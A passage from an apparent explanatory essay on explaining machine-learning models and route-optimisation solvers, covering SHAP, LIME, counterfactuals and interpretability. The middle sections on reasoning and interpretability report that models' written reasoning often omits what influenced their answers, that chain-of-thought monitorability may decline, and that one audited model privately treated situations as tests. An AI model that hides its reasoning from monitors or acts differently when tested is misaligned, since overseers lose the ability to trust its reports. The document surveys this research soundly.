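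If customer H asks why she got the longer slot, the company could answer "Because your wiring is old," which is true of the first model. But the second model also takes old wiring into account and would have refused her the slot. The difference between the models comes from a random number that the computer drew before it processed any jobs. Once the company installs one of them, H will get the same answer every time she asks, so repeating the request will never reveal the problem. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes this as locking in one deterministic score out of a range of possible ones. Lending raises the same difficulty with more at stake, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the case in which an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

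The company could honestly tell H that its records do not settle her case. It could check this fairly easily by training several models and seeing where they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend passing such cases to a human expert, and in their experiments, setting these cases aside made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable. Agreement between models does not guarantee a correct prediction, however, since they also found images that all fifty networks got wrong.

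### How LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

Suppose the company has settled on one network and the dispatcher only wants to know why this network predicts 100 minutes for F, who has old wiring in a large house. The two best-known tools for such questions are SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, and LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a year earlier. Both ask the network about variations on F and summarise the answers as one number per feature. With everything else about the job fixed, the network predicts:

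| | Small home | Large home |
|---|---|---|
| New wiring | 40 min | 50 min |
| Old wiring | 60 min | 100 min |

SHAP uses *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. The calculation starts from a baseline, here a small home with new wiring, and changes one feature at a time until it reaches F. If the wiring changes first, it adds 20 minutes and the size then adds 40. If the size changes first, it adds 10 and the wiring then adds 50. The Shapley value is the average over both orders: 35 minutes for the wiring and 25 for the size. These add up to the 60 minutes between the baseline and F.

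For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is the sum, over every set S of other features, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]. Here v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have F's values and the rest have baseline values, and |S| is the number of features in S. With twenty features, there are 524,288 such sets for each feature, so the software usually samples some of them. It also often averages over a sample of past customers instead of using a single baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that two runs can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

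LIME fits a *local surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the network near one input. LIME generates variations on F, gets the network's prediction for each, gives more weight to those that resemble F, and fits a linear formula by weighted least squares. If F gets weight 1, a home that differs in one feature gets 1/2, and a home that differs in both gets 1/4, the best-fitting formula is 26.7 minutes, plus 40 for old wiring, plus 30 for a large home. Real applications have more features, and LIME keeps only a few so that the formula stays short.

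### What the numbers leave out

SHAP attributes 35 minutes to the wiring, while LIME attributes 40 for the same customer and network. Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) summarises earlier work by Krishna and colleagues, who found that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve these conflicts.

An explanation depends as much on the method's settings as on the method. If the baseline is a small home with old wiring, the wiring explains none of F's 100 minutes, because F has old wiring too. If LIME gives nearly all the weight to F and the homes closest to it, the wiring accounts for almost 50 minutes, and if it weights all four homes equally, the wiring accounts for 35. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives a more extreme example in an appendix, where choosing a different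 range for a curved function changes the explanation from "raises the score" to "lowers the score".

These results need not contradict each other, because one number correctly answers "why 100 minutes and not 40?" and the other correctly answers "why 100 and not 60?" But the dispatcher sees a bar chart that shows "wiring: 35" without the question that number answers.

An explanation can also misdescribe the model. The LIME formula gives 26.7 minutes for a small home with new wiring, where the network predicts 40, because no linear formula can capture the extra time that old wiring takes in a large house. People can also cause such errors deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race for real people but used a harmless feature for the artificial variations that the two tools generate, so the tools reported the harmless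 feature. An auditor who has only a SHAP chart from the vendor therefore has little evidence of how the model makes decisions.

A third objection is that the numbers may not contain the information people need. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) observes that engineers may hand over a ranked list of influential variables when the decision-maker wants to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention. For example, a network's predicted time might rise with the age of the wiring up to 40 years and then fall, because very old wiring has usually been replaced. If age is the only feature and the prediction is 20 minutes above average at both 35 and 45 years, the Shapley value of age is 20 in both cases, even though one more year raises the first prediction and lowers the second.

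*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this formally for methods whose numbers add up to the difference from the baseline and whose numbers for the sum of two models are the sums of the numbers for each. SHAP has both properties. For reasonably flexible models, such methods can turn out to be no better than random guessing at inferring how the prediction responds to a change in a feature, although they may still do well on a particular model. A simple alternative for the dispatcher, which the paper recommends, is to change the feature and run the network again.

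Finally, an explanation of one model may not carry over to another that is just as good. Thackshanaramana notes that for a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average. If half of the homes in the electricians' records are old and large, both averages are 0.5. Both of the two-weight models predict 30 minutes for an old, large home. In the first model, the Shapley values are 10.5 minutes for the wiring and 4.5 for the size. In the second, they are 5 and 10, which reverses the ranking of the two causes.

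For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. On tables of data, networks with different starting weights generally differed most in which features mattered, even when they predicted the same class. On images, the choice of what to vary made less difference.

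Thackshanaramana compared different kinds of model across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answers, the rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the conflict was between models of different kinds, such as decision trees and linear models. Two models can give the same answers but assign quite different scores, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. It is still a problem for a bank that has promised to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal.

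### Rudin's argument for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes is often the wrong project. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, and its user doesn't know where.

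She next argues that people usually accept this for the sake of accuracy, but often gain none when the data are tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Her group found a list of three short rules about age, sex and prior offences that was about as accurate. Such results might be common, because a large Rashomon set, with a great many models nearly as good as the best, may well include a simple one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat this multiplicity as an opportunity, because a company can choose a readable model without giving up accuracy.

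One reply is that Rudin's first step rules out too much, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The network predicts 60 minutes more for F than for a small home with new wiring" is a partial explanation, and it is true. The step is a sound objection to surrogates such as LIME's formula, which give wrong answers for some cases, but not to every post-hoc explanation.

The more common reply is that many problems do not come as tables. The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, which mean nothing individually, and nobody has a short list of rules that can produce a competent letter. Even with tables, the best simple model can be hard to find. Vidal and Ferry describe choosing the best small subset of features for a linear model as NP-hard, though exact solvers can now do it for hundreds to a few thousand features. A decision tree with five thousand branches is also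 too large for a person to understand, even though decision trees are classed as interpretable.

Readable models do not get rid of multiplicity either. The two-weight models are as interpretable as a model can be, yet the answer for customer H still depended on the seed. Reading the weights would at least let the dispatcher see that the model adds 21 minutes for old wiring alone, ask what the evidence for that is, and discover that there is none. Rudin's advice to try a simple model first, and to use a complicated one only if there is good reason to, seems right for predicting visit times from a few columns, but nobody has a simple alternative to a language model.

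### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is again a temperature. If the only candidates are two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then scores the next token based on the longer text. One unlikely draw near the beginning can therefore change the rest of the answer.

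At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, but the answers can still differ because of rounding, as the test of Qwen3-8B showed. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a larger model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

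They traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. The answer one user gets can thus depend on how many other people are using the server. After He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

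Some outputs vary simply because the model's input or weights have changed, even though the user typed the same words. A chat service may put the date, the user's saved preferences or fresh search results in front of the prompt, and the company may replace the model without changing the product's name.

Removing all of this would make it possible to replay a run, but a replay explains no more about Feynman than it did about customer F. Repeated runs are more informative, as they were with the solver. If twenty runs split eleven to nine between two answers, any explanation of why the model gave its answer has to include chance.

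### How far written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* looks like what the dispatcher wanted from the solver, a list of steps in plain words, each supporting the next. But she can use it to retrace the answer only if those steps produced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the answer.

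In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are nearly two years old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The test is still a good one because it establishes what influenced the answer without relying on the model's account.

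*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation justifies the answer, just as customer C's time window justified the southern route, but it doesn't describe how the model computed it.

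A hint can change a model's answer without any intermediate steps, so the model does not have to mention it in its written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a strong case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that hard problems are different. They argue that if a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, a reader can inspect those results.

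This is becoming less reassuring, because models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

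### Where interpretability research stands

When the text leaves things out, researchers can look at neuron activity. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to identify the parts of a network that represent recognisable concepts and work out how they interact. For years, the main obstacle seemed to be *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if their activities are (1, 0) for the first concept, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. To test for the first concept, a later neuron multiplies each activity by the matching number in (1, 0) and adds the products. The total is 1 if the first concept is present and −0.5 if either of the others is, and changing negative totals to zero keeps the other two from registering. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But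 someone who watches only the first neuron cannot tell the second concept from the third, because its activity is −0.5 for both. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, and then had to interpret those networks.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence and that the neurons themselves are mostly interpretable. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activity) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the number depends on what counts as one function.

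Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer firmer evidence in the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a judge model, which could then predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as against random text. They also concede that some neurons have several meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe one in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. Facts in their experiments were spread over many neurons, but most of the neurons involved were related to the fact.

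If all of this holds up, the parts of a network would be readable, which is a real advance on 2023, when researchers could make sense of very few neurons, but the whole would still be too large for a person to survey. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the descriptions for a single token in the largest model would take about a hundred working days. Cammarata could answer that neurons form circuits, and that a reader might take in each circuit as one step, but researchers still need to find out whether circuits are tidy enough for that.

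Two of the leading interpretability teams have adopted more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

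One of the newer tools translates a network's activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a list of activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description conveyed more information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests, although its output did not mention this. The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind in monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

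### Optimisers that come out of training or search

The company could also replace its hand-written solver with a *learned optimiser*, of which there are two very different kinds. One is a neural network that builds the routes itself. Kool, van Hoof and Welling trained such a network in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2019). At each step, the network assigns a probability to every customer who is still waiting, and the program picks one as the next stop. Training adjusts the weights so that choices which led to short routes become more likely. On random round trips through 100 cities, always taking the most probable city gave routes about 4.5 per cent longer than the shortest possible ones. A dispatcher who asks why the electrician drives to F next can learn that F had a probability of 0.62, but this only restates the network's output without explaining it.

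The other kind produces a program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes one such system, FunSearch. A person writes a function that scores solutions, and a language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. The computer runs the new program on test problems, keeps it if it works, and repeats the cycle. The method is much like a genetic algorithm whose mutations come from a language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends it to larger programs. It found a short rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

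People can learn something from reading such a program. FunSearch produced a new rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The researchers could see from the code that the new rule did this only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise chose a bin with more space left over. They could also see a reason for this, since small gaps tend to stay empty.

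For the electricians, a search of this kind might return the rule "go next to the customer with the lowest value of distance in kilometres plus 0.4 times the minutes until the time window closes". Customer F is 6 kilometres away with 40 minutes left, which gives 22. Customer G is 4 kilometres away with 90 minutes left, which gives 40. The electrician goes to F, and the dispatcher can retrace the decision by hand. She can also work out that any factor above 0.04 would have led to the same choice, and see that the rule does not account for how evenly the work is shared.

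She cannot learn from the code why the factor is 0.4, or why choosing stops this way should keep routes short over a whole day. Another run of the search might have returned a different rule that did equally well on the test problems but sent the electrician to G. The reason to use 0.4 is that it produced shorter plans on those problems than the alternatives the search happened to try, and someone who had never seen the code could check that just as well.

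## Partial explanations of an optimised solution

Whichever solver the company uses, the dispatcher ends up with a plan, the customers' data and a way to measure any other plan. With these she can answer some questions about the plan even if nobody can follow the search that found it. She can ask what rules out an alternative, what would have to change for it to be the better plan, and what good plans for these customers have in common.

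### Turning "why not?" into a constraint

Suppose on another day the dispatcher wants to know why Ana, one of the electricians, does not visit customer K. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMxMIP, a method for answering such contrastive questions. It applies to mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. The routing problem can be written this way, with an unknown that is 1 if Ana visits K and 0 if she does not.

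The method first turns the question into a constraint. "Why does Ana not visit K?" becomes "Ana visits K", and "Why does Ana visit L?" would become "Ana does not visit L". The program adds this constraint to the problem's existing ones, along with a requirement that the total distance not exceed that of the present plan. Then it tests whether any plan meets every condition. If none does, some of the conditions conflict, and that conflict is the answer to the question.

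Most of the conditions have nothing to do with K, so listing them all would be a poor answer. The program instead extracts an *irreducible infeasible subsystem* (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, although the rest can if any one is removed.

In Ana's case, K and L each need a one-hour visit, and both are at home only from 10:00 to 11:30. L has a solar installation that only Ana is qualified to repair. If Ana also visited K, she would have to fit two hours of work into 90 minutes. The IIS has five members:

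- Ana visits K (the dispatcher's question).
- Ana visits L.
- The visit to K falls between 10:00 and 11:30.
- The visit to L falls between 10:00 and 11:30.
- Ana does one job at a time.

Any four of these can hold together. Without the third, for example, Ana could visit K in the afternoon.

A standard way to find such a set is the *deletion filter*, which starts with the full list of constraints and leaves them out one at a time. If the program leaves out another customer's time window, the rest still conflict, so it discards that window. If it leaves out K's window, the conflict disappears, so it puts the window back. After one pass through the list, only the five constraints above remain.

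The IIS does not include the distance limit, so Ana could not visit K no matter how far the company let her drive. If a second electrician were qualified to repair L's installation, Ana could visit K, but the plan might become longer. If it did, the IIS would include the distance limit, and the answer would be that every plan in which Ana visits K is longer than the current one.

Lera-Leri and colleagues deliberately do not calculate how much longer, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer causes to numerical comparisons. A dispatcher would probably want the number anyway, since she might accept one extra kilometre to please a regular customer but not thirty. To get it, someone has to solve the problem again with Ana assigned to K. An IIS that includes the distance limit can also be long. The total distance depends on where every customer lives, so the set may contain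 most of the day's jobs even though nothing can be dropped from it.

A problem can also contain several conflicts, and the solver returns only one. Suppose K's job also needs a ladder that does not fit in Ana's van. The explanation the dispatcher received was true, but it left out the ladder, so she might phone L, agree on a later visit, and still be unable to send Ana to K.

An IIS explains the problem by showing which rules and customers' needs exclude the alternative, but it does not explain how the solver arrived at the present plan.

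### Putting the conflict into words

An IIS is a set of formulas, so a dispatcher needs a translation. In one of Lera-Leri and colleagues' examples, a program plans which subjects a student takes in each of six semesters, and the student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The IIS contains the question and eight rules of the degree. Programming Fundamentals must come before two other subjects taught only in spring, and one of those must come before a compulsory subject taught only in autumn. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 could not complete this sequence within the six semesters.

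LLMxMIP has a language model write this up, but first arranges the constraints in a *graph of reasons*. It turns each constraint into a short sentence and links any two that share an unknown. In Ana's case, the rule that she does one job at a time would link the constraints about K to those about L.

To test whether the graph helps, Lera-Leri and colleagues had GPT-4o write two explanations for each of 130 questions, 65 about degree plans and 65 about project schedules. It wrote one explanation from the graph and the other from the same constraints as an unlinked list. For degree plans, the explanations mentioned 84 per cent of the reasons on average with the graph and 64 per cent without it. For project schedules, the figures were 85 and 69 per cent. The graph made no real difference for conflicts with fewer than five reasons.

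This measure counts the reasons in a text but doesn't show whether a reader understands them. By a standard readability formula, the explanations of degree plans required about 21 years of formal education, with or without the graph, although they were intended for undergraduates. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan a study with students but have not yet run it. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so current models may gain less from the graph.

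In many cases the method is fast enough to use in a conversation. For the project schedules, which had up to 90 activities, finding the optimal schedule took a median of 31 seconds and finding an IIS took about 3.

### When the search missed a better plan

Sometimes the program finds no conflict, which means that the dispatcher's alternative is at least as good as the present plan. Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that the solver has found a true optimum, so in their case the two plans must be equally good. In their example, Programming Fundamentals could have moved to semester 3 at no loss, and their method correctly found no conflict. The question implied that there was an obstacle, and a language model that had only the plan and the data gave a false one, answering that the move would break the rules on prerequisites.

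Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms do not guarantee an optimum. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) lists chance, design faults and errors in the objective among the reasons why a genetic algorithm's result can fall short. If the present plan is 212 kilometres long, a 205-kilometre plan in which Ana visits K may exist. If it does, the true answer to a dispatcher who asks why Ana does not visit K is that the search missed the shorter plan. No fact about K, L or Ana justifies the present plan, and inventing a reason would defend it against a dispatcher who was right to object.

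The program can tell a tie from a miss by running the test again and requiring a strictly shorter plan. The dispatcher's question then has five possible answers.

| Result of the test | Answer to "Why does Ana not visit K?" |
|---|---|
| Conflict without the distance limit | She cannot, however far she drives |
| Conflict that includes the distance limit | She could, but every such plan is longer |
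| A plan of the same length | She could, at no cost |
| A shorter plan | The search missed a better plan |
| No result in the time available | Unknown |

The first two answers are valid even if the present plan is not optimal. If every plan in which Ana visits K is longer than 212 kilometres, that holds whatever the optimum is. But it does not show that the rest of the plan is optimal. There may be a 205-kilometre plan in which Ana still does not visit K and two other customers change electricians.

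The dispatcher could find such a plan by asking about every customer in turn. Any shorter plan must either give at least one customer to a different electrician or change the order of visits within a route. For a plan with fifteen customers, she could ask "Why does this electrician visit this customer?" fifteen times and have the program look for a strictly shorter plan each time. If all fifteen tests ended in a conflict, a shorter plan could only come from reordering the visits within routes. A route with four customers has just 24 possible orders, so a program could try them all. If none were shorter, the plan would be proved optimal.

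A test can end in a conflict only if the program proves that no suitable plan exists, which can be as hard as proving optimality. The company may be using simulated annealing because it cannot wait for such a proof. A faster option is to assign K to Ana and run simulated annealing again. If the new run returns 205 kilometres, the dispatcher has her answer and a better plan. If it returns 219, this is some evidence that K belongs with someone else, but the second search may have missed a better plan too.

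### Counterfactual explanations

An IIS shows which constraints conflict, but not how much they would have to be relaxed. A counterfactual explanation would be "If customer C could wait until 10:20, a best plan would put F on the northern route." This helps the dispatcher because she can phone C and ask.

Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) distinguish weak and strong counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*. Suppose the user wants a plan with a certain property, here that F is on the northern route. A change to the data is a *weak* counterfactual explanation if at least one optimal plan for the changed data has that property, and a *strong* one if every such plan does.

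Suppose the shortest plan is 212 kilometres long, the shortest plan with F in the north is 215, and that northern plan uses a road that no southern plan uses. If the road were 3 kilometres shorter, the two plans would tie at 212, so this change is a weak counterfactual. If it were 4 kilometres shorter, the northern plan would be shorter, at 211, so that change is a strong one. These are the smallest such changes in whole kilometres. If fractions were allowed, there would be no smallest strong change, because 3.1 kilometres would be enough, and so would 3.01 and 3.001. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this by allowing only discrete values.

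To find the smallest weak counterfactual, one has to solve an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Let p₀ be the present data, H the set of data the user is willing to consider, δ(p, p₀) the size of the change from p₀ to p, and f(x, p) the length of plan x under data p. The problem is to

minimise δ(p, p₀) over all p in H, such that some plan x in D minimises f(x, p) over all plans that are feasible under p.

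The strong version requires every plan that minimises f(x, p) to be in D. In both versions, one has to find the best plan under a change to tell whether the change works.

If only the distances can change, a program can find the smallest weak counterfactual iteratively. It keeps a list of rival plans, initially empty. At each step, it finds the smallest change that makes some northern plan at least as short as every rival on the list, then solves the routing problem with the changed distances. If the resulting plan is shorter than the northern plan, the program adds that plan to the list and repeats the step. Otherwise, the change is the smallest weak counterfactual.

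### What counterfactuals cost to compute

Engelhardt and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a counterfactual exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. The hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ would probably remain hard even for a computer that could answer every question in NP instantly.

The exact methods were tested on problems in which a program picks the cheapest set of items with enough total weight. There were at most 40 items, and the data could change by at most 5 per cent. Of 960 runs, 668 found the smallest counterfactual, 250 showed that none existed within the allowed range, and 42 reached the ten-hour time limit. Problems with 40 items are very small, and ordinary solvers usually solve them almost at once.

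Finding a counterfactual can take much less computing time when little is allowed to change. Engelhardt and colleagues also took 44 subproblems from an exact method for vehicle routing, with 45 to 262 locations each, and looked for the smallest change that would remove a given location from a best path. They found a weak counterfactual in 22 cases, in 15 seconds on average.

In five of those 22 cases no change was needed, because the original data already satisfied the condition. If the present solution is optimal, the dispatcher's alternative is equally good. If the present solution comes from a stochastic solver, the alternative may be better and the search may have missed it, as when the program finds no conflict.

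A company could also settle for a counterfactual that is small but perhaps not the smallest. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) tests random changes to the data and trains a decision tree to separate those that work from those that don't. It then looks for the smallest change in the regions that the tree marks as promising. Both this method and the exact one found a counterfactual on 125 of 159 item-picking problems. The median time fell from 989 seconds to 21, and the median change was less than 3 per cent larger. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it could use fractional changes and the exact one could not.

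The faster method missed 13 counterfactuals that the exact one found. Like the solver whose plan it is supposed to explain, it can miss something that exists, so a failed search never shows that there is nothing to find.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) applied the idea to electricity networks, where a grid operator may have to justify passing over a cheap generator. In a small example, the cheapest of five generators produced only 234 of a possible 500 megawatts, and the user asked why it did not produce at least 400. It would have done so if demand at one point in the network had been 190 megawatts instead of 140. Several power lines were at their limits, and the extra demand relieved one of them. A different line's limit appeared to be the most costly, so a user who looked only at the original solution might have blamed the wrong line.

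In another example, a program decided which generators to run in each hour of the day, and it used an expensive generator in the morning because a cheaper one could not increase its output fast enough to match the steep rise in demand between 6:00 and 8:00. If demand at 7:00 had been about 18 megawatts lower, the cheaper generator could have run instead.

Fritz and Bukhsh tried two standard methods on 200 questions about power flows in a network with 300 nodes. Neither method answered any of the questions within the ten minutes allowed for each. They then used 5,000 earlier solutions as a shortcut. For example, if a power line had never reached its limit in those solutions, they assumed it would not reach it in the new one. With this shortcut, all 200 questions were answered, in 6.6 seconds on average. For the hourly schedules on the same network, a similar shortcut raised the number of questions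 answered from 162 to 183 out of 200.

The shortcut works less well when the true counterfactual lies outside past experience. Across all the hourly schedules, it made the changes about 13 per cent larger than necessary on average, but one was about thirty times as large as necessary. A user who received that answer would think the alternative was much harder to reach than it was.

### What counterfactuals leave out

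Counterfactuals explain how the best plans depend on the data, not how a particular solver behaves. "If the road were 4 kilometres shorter, F would be on the northern route" is true of the shortest plans. A stochastic solver might still return a southern plan, because it might miss the optimum with the shorter road too. If the counterfactual is weak, even an exact solver could return the southern plan, because it ties with the northern one.

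The answer also depends on what the user allows to change. If only road lengths can change, the dispatcher gets an explanation she can't act on. If time windows can change too, someone has to decide whether a ten-minute change to C's window counts as larger or smaller than a 3-kilometre change to a road's length, and that decision can affect which change is the smallest.

### Patterns in many solutions

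An IIS or a counterfactual concerns one alternative at a time. A genetic algorithm that evaluates a million plans also produces a lot of evidence about which choices tend to appear in plans with short routes.

*Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* (Singh, Brownlee and Cairns, 2022) uses this evidence to train a surrogate model to predict a solution's objective value from its choices. LIME's local surrogate is similar, but it approximates a neural network instead of an objective. Singh and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm on four standard puzzles with 100 yes-or-no choices each. They took the best solution, reversed one choice at a time, and used the surrogate to predict how much better or worse the result would be. A large predicted change means the choice is important. They also compared a surrogate trained only on the first generation with one trained on all 100 generations, to see what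 information the search had gained.

For the electricians, a surrogate might predict that moving F would add 9 kilometres and moving E would add half a kilometre. The dispatcher does not need this hint, because a computer can add up the true distances in a fraction of a second. A surrogate is more useful when one evaluation takes an hour, as it can with an engineering simulation. Changing one choice at a time also misses combinations. Moving F alone or G alone may add a lot of distance, while moving them together saves distance.

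Singh and colleagues also regard the surrogate as showing what the algorithm has learned. This is reasonable in their experiments, where the algorithm used the surrogate for some of its evaluations, so the surrogate influenced the search. A surrogate trained only after the run summarises the plans that the search visited but played no part in choosing them.

Catalano and colleagues look for combinations directly. They define a *partial solution* as a pattern that fixes some choices, leaves the others open, and tends to occur in good solutions. In the eight-digit plans for customers A to H, the pattern `*****23*` gives F to electrician 2 and G to electrician 3, and each asterisk allows any electrician.

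Each pattern is scored on three measures, using solutions that have already been evaluated. *Simplicity* is the number of open choices. *Mean fitness* is the average quality of the solutions that contain the pattern. *Atomicity* measures whether the fixed choices belong together.

The atomicity calculation for the electricians gives each plan one point for every kilometre by which it is shorter than the longest plan in the collection. For each fixed digit, p is the share of all points that belongs to plans with the whole pattern, q is the share that belongs to plans with that digit, and r is the share that belongs to plans with the rest of the pattern. The digit's contribution is p × log(p/(q × r)), and the pattern's atomicity is the lowest contribution among its digits.

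Suppose plans with F on route 2 have half of the points, plans with G on route 3 also have half, and plans with both have 40 per cent. With natural logarithms, each digit contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.19. If the two choices were unrelated, plans with both would have about 25 per cent of the points, and the contribution would be zero. Adding an unrelated digit for customer A would also reduce the pattern's atomicity to zero. The measure therefore helps to exclude choices that appear in good plans only because they accompanied something useful.

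Partial solutions explain what makes solutions to a problem good, and the dispatcher can see which of them her own plan contains. Two good patterns can be incompatible, for instance if F fits well with G in the south and equally well with B in the north. This can explain why very different plans are almost equally short. A pattern that is good on average may therefore be missing from the best plan, so its absence does not prove that a plan is poor. Catalano and colleagues' algorithm found such patterns in standard test puzzles with a reasonable amount of computation, but they did not test whether the patterns help users.

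A *backbone* is a stricter kind of pattern, made up of the choices that all optimal solutions share. The idea comes mainly from research on logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. If F's place on the southern route belongs to the backbone, every optimal plan puts F there. When a plan is known to be optimal, the conflict test can check this by requiring F to leave the southern route without making the plan longer. If that is impossible, F's place is part of the backbone.

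However, if the electricians are interchangeable, two of them can swap entire routes without changing the total distance, so no customer has the same electrician in every best plan. F and G may instead be on the same route in every best plan. The patterns that Catalano and colleagues mine fix individual values, so they cannot represent this directly.

A company that cannot find all the optimal plans can approximate the backbone by running its solver several times. If F and G share a route in all ten runs, while E joins them in only six, E's place probably depends more on luck or matters less to the total. Agreement between the runs is not proof, because simulated annealing moves one customer at a time, and all ten runs could miss a shorter plan that requires moving two customers at once.

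## How being unable to inspect a system affects users' trust

Researchers often justify explanations of a system's outputs by arguing that people distrust what they cannot inspect, so a dispatcher will make more use of a solver that explains its plans. But people who say they distrust opaque systems may follow them anyway. The dispatcher may also be better off without explanations if they make people trust a bad solver as readily as a good one.

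### What engineers and planners say they want

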